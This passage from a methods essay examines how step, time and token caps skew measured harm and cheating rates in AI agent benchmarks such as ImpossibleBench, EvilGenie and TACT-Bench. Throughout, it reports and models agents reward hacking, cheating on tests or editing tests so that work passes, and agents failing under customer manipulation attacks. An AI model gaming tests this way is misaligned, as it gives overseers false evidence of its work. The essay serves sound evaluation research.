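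Ling and colleagues calculate the share of executed actions that break a rule and separately report how often the agent took no action. Readers need both figures because the first leaves out cases where the agent took no action. If an agent breaks a rule in 10 cases out of 100 and takes no action in 40, its violation rate is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%.

Agents that do very little can distort a comparison in the same way, whether or not a limit is the cause. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest reward hacking rate in *BAITBENCH*, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the remaining runs its rate was 46.8%, close to the next lowest overall rate, GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

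### Different limits within one study

GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one set of ImpossibleBench tasks, in which agents had 50 turns to work on large software projects with a full set of tools. It cheated in 2.9% of another set, in which agents had 10 turns to write single functions without tools. The tasks and tools probably account for much of the gap, but the turn limit also differed, and Zhong and colleagues did not vary it separately.

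When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate on the software projects rose from 33% to 38%, and success on the ordinary versions rose from 80% to 83%. They suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The cheating rate could also have risen because each submission is another chance to pass by cheating.

In TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues set higher step caps for longer attacks so that the harness would not end a conversation before the customer had finished. The basic attack has a cap of 50 steps. The cap is 100 if the customer either spreads the attack over more messages or first makes an honest, unrelated request, and 200 if the customer does both. A single cap of 50 would have looked more equal but could have cut off the longest attacks.

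No episode reached its cap, but exposure still differed because the conversations varied in length. With the basic attack, the customer sent an average of 8.7 messages and the agents failed in 39.3% of episodes. When the customer made an honest request first, the customer sent an average of 11.3 messages and the agents failed in 56.3% of episodes.

Length does not seem to be the main reason for this increase. The honest request makes up part of the longer conversation, and the scoring ignores errors in that part. For two of the models, the failure rate was 57.2% when an honest request was added, but 39.9% when the attack was spread over more messages to make the conversation about as long. The researchers think the honest request builds trust.

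Gabor and colleagues gave every agent ten minutes but used two setups. The first used the coding companies' own harnesses and left reasoning effort at its default, which is medium for OpenAI's Codex. The second used a standard agent from UK AISI's Inspect, with reasoning effort set to high for OpenAI's reasoning models. A model that reasons more before each action has time for fewer actions in ten minutes. The testing script also stopped after one failed test in the first setup and after three in the second, so the agents got different amounts of feedback. Gabor and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

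Their limit of six seconds per test case, like the one in Anthropic's summing task, applies to the program and not to the agent.

Evaluations that combine several benchmarks inherit all of these differences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, describe A2E, software that runs many harnesses on many benchmarks. Its limits depend on the kind of task:

| Benchmark | Turns | Tokens per reply | Seconds per model call | Seconds per run |
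|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench family, customer service | 30 | 4,096 | 180 | 1,100 |
| DeepSearchQA, web research | 8 | 4,096 | 180 | 620 |
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 8 | 16,384 | 600 | 1,700 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | No overall cap | No overall cap | No overall cap | 600 to 12,000, depending on the task |

The engine uses the same limits for every harness on a given task, so comparisons within a row are reasonably fair. Limits differ between tasks, however, and the agent has 30 turns in customer service but eight in web research. These benchmarks measure performance, but if a safety test used the same limits and found a higher harm rate in customer service, researchers could not attribute the difference to the subject matter alone.

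A run can hit its time limit before its turn limit. In customer service, the limits of 1,100 seconds and 30 turns allow about 37 seconds per turn, so a model that takes 60 seconds per turn gets only 18 turns. In web research, A2E retries a failed model call up to twice, so one call that times out on all three attempts could use 540 of the 620 seconds.

Even two runs that reach the same time limit can differ greatly in exposure. Wang and colleagues describe two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on a Terminal-Bench task to update and install scientific software. In Google's ADK harness, the agent made six tool calls and only inspected the system. In LangGraph, it took 22 tool steps, got the software working and ran out of time before the final tests. Both runs scored zero. If this had been a safety test and neither agent had done harm, both would have counted as equally safe, although the ADK agent had barely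 acted on the system.

### Three harnesses with the same step cap

*What Does a Harness Buy?* tried to equalise the limits of three coding harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) by capping each at 300 steps, not counting calls by subagents.

Time limits were harder to equalise. On the researchers' own servers, each step in Claude Code took about twice as long as in the other two harnesses, so the researchers generally gave it 36,000 seconds per task and the others 18,000. But OpenCode had only 5,760 seconds on the hardest tasks with one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

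The table counts this model's failed attempts that ended at a limit, out of 492 tasks in each harness.

| Limit | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Context window | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Time | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Length of one reply | 1 | 0 | 33 |

None of these attempts ended because of the limit the researchers made equal. The context window mattered most for mini-SWE-agent, which does not compact its history. The length of a single reply mattered most for OpenCode, because it does not continue a reply that breaks off at its cap of 32,000 tokens.

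To test whether the unequal limits affected the results, the researchers gave OpenCode 36,000 seconds on the hardest tasks. It passed 32 of 89 attempts, up from 31, so the shorter time limit did not explain its lower score with this model. The gain was larger when they raised the cap on replies to 131,000 tokens. On tasks where an attempt had hit the old cap, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86, although the difference could still be chance (p = 0.076).

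The study measured success, but a safety test would have the same problem. In OpenCode, 33 attempts ended early, and the agent had no chance to act unsafely after that. OpenCode could therefore look safer than the other harnesses just because it stopped more often.

### The same cap leaves some models less slack

Suppose two models work on the login task with a cap of 30 steps. One usually needs 15 steps and the other 28. The faster model can waste up to 15 steps on a wrong idea and still finish, while the slower model can waste only two.

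Token budgets have the same effect. Without one, the three harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?* each passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers then recounted the finished runs, treating any run with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. Their typical outputs were 6,400, 7,300 and 9,900 tokens respectively, so the pass rate under this budget mostly reflects how much text each harness produces.

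A limit that leaves some models more spare steps than others can reverse their ranking by harm rate. In an invented example, a fast model and a slow model each attempt an honest repair, then decide whether to edit the test instead. With plenty of steps left, the fast model edits the test in 20% of episodes and the slow model in 30%. The fast model always reaches this decision by step 30, but the slow model reaches it by then in only 60% of episodes.

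| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 steps | 20% | 30% |
| Hidden cap of 30 steps | 20% | 18% |
| Announced cap of 30 steps | 20% | 30% |

With the hidden cap, the slow model looks safer because 40% of its episodes end before it decides whether to edit the test. In the last row, the cap is visible to the model, which has only a step or two left when it decides, and it edits the test in 50% of its decisions instead of 30%. Only 60% of episodes get that far, so the overall rate is 30%. This is the same rate as with a cap of 100, even though the tighter cap cut off many episodes and made the model more likely to edit the test in the rest.

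Pressure could also make a safer model look worse. If the slow model edited the test in 15% of episodes with plenty of steps left and in 40% of its decisions near the limit, its measured rate would rise from 15% to 24%, above the fast model's 20%.

A tester could give each model twice the steps it usually needs, or 30 for the fast model and 56 for the slow one. Both would have the same relative slack, but the slow model would have almost twice as many steps in which to do harm. No single cap gives the models both equal slack and equal opportunity to do harm, so comparing them requires results at more than one cap.

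### False links between capability and safety

If weaker models work more slowly, a tight cap can make harm appear to increase with capability. In the next invented example, three models differ in how often they get far enough to decide whether to cheat before reaching the cap.

| | Weak model | Medium model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the decision | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Measured rate if all cheat in 30% of decisions | 15% | 22.5% | 30% |
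| Measured rate if they cheat in 60%, 40% and 30% of decisions | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the second row, all three models are equally likely to cheat when they can, but the stronger ones look more dangerous. In the third row, stronger models are less likely to cheat, but the cap hides this.

Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. The cap may have contributed, because an agent counts as cheating only if it passes the tests before reaching the cap. They also found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier. They suggest that agents may need more time to understand the code in the harder tasks. But stronger models may also be better at finding ways to cheat, and nobody has rerun the benchmark with a larger cap to see how much of the pattern remains. Differences in capability also don't explain all of the results, since Claude Opus 4.1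 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Gabor and colleagues found the opposite pattern among Anthropic's reasoning models, which cheated less as they became more capable. Most of the problems in EvilGenie have an honest solution, and a stronger model is more likely to find it within ten minutes and so have no reason to cheat. They caution that newer models may still cheat on problems harder than those in the benchmark. When the tasks and time limit stay fixed, each new model is under less time pressure than the last, so a falling harm rate may partly reflect easier conditions.

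### What a study should report

In a position paper cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to disclose the harness whenever they compare agents. For a harm rate, the name of the harness is not enough. Readers need the following:

- Every limit and its unit, including limits on single replies, commands and the length of tool results. The report should state whether subagents' steps count and whether time includes waiting for the model.
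- The exact words in which the agent learned of each limit, and any counter or timer it could see.
- How many episodes each limit ended, for each model, and how the study scored them.
- The number of steps the agents used, with the spread as well as the average.
- The share of episodes with an unsafe action by each step, so that readers can compare studies at the same point.
- Results for at least two settings of the limit most likely to matter.

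For the login task, such a report could be short. Agents could make up to 50 tool calls, including calls by subagents, and the instructions stated this limit. None of the 400 episodes reached the two-hour time limit. The median episode used 22 calls, and 48 episodes (12%) reached the call limit without an unsafe action. The harm rate was 9% by call 25 and 14% by call 50. With an announced limit of 100 calls, it was 8% by call 25, 13% by call 50 and 17% by call 100.

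A reader could see from these invented figures that the two groups behaved much alike over the first 50 calls, and that the higher final rate with 100 calls came mostly from the additional calls. If the studies had reported only their harm rates, 14% in one and 17% in the other, the reader could not have told why they differed.

Even without results from a second limit setting, the share of truncated episodes helps bound the harm rate without a limit. If the agents had not known about the limit, removing it could not have made an unsafe episode safe, but any of the 12% that ended early might have become unsafe. The harm rate without the limit would therefore be between 14% and 26%, apart from random variation. When no episode reaches the limit, as in TACT-Bench, this uncertainty disappears.

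A study that compares two settings should also repeat one of them unchanged, because results vary from run to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 0.2 percentage points on 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the researchers repeated both runs, the difference was 3.4 points. A tester who had changed a limit between the original runs and the repeats could easily have attributed the increase to the limit.

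### Realistic limits and the cost of more runs

Deployed agents have limits too, so a company may want to test its agent only under the limits its product uses. The harness should then also handle a reached limit the way the product does. Anthropic's platform can pause a session and resume it with a larger budget, and Hermes Agent asks for a summary. If a test of such a product simply ends the episode, the agent is in a different situation than it would be in deployment, even though the limit is the same.

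Product limits are less suitable for comparing models. If one company allows 30 steps and another allows 200, each harm rate describes a product, and the difference between the rates gives little evidence about which model is more likely to do harm at a given step. Companies also change their limits, so a rate measured under only one limit can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Testing under both the product's limits and a generous cap would help evaluators describe products and compare models.

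Testing a second setting need not double the number of runs. A tester can estimate the effect of a lower hidden cap without new runs by cutting saved logs at an earlier step. For a higher cap, it may be enough to rerun the tasks on which agents hit the original cap. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tested a higher cap on OpenCode's replies using only the 73 tasks on which an attempt had hit the old one. Running each task twice with each cap took 292 attempts, whereas the full set of 447 tasks would have required 1,788.

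They reran those 73 tasks under the old cap instead of relying on the earlier results. Some attempts had reached the cap by bad luck and would have done better the second time under any cap, so comparing the new runs with the original failures would have exaggerated the benefit of the higher cap.

A safety tester can use the same method if the agents don't know about the limit. If they do know, the limit may also have affected episodes that ended well before the cap, for example by making an agent skip a safety check to save steps. The tester should rerun a random sample of all the tasks, including those the agents finished early.
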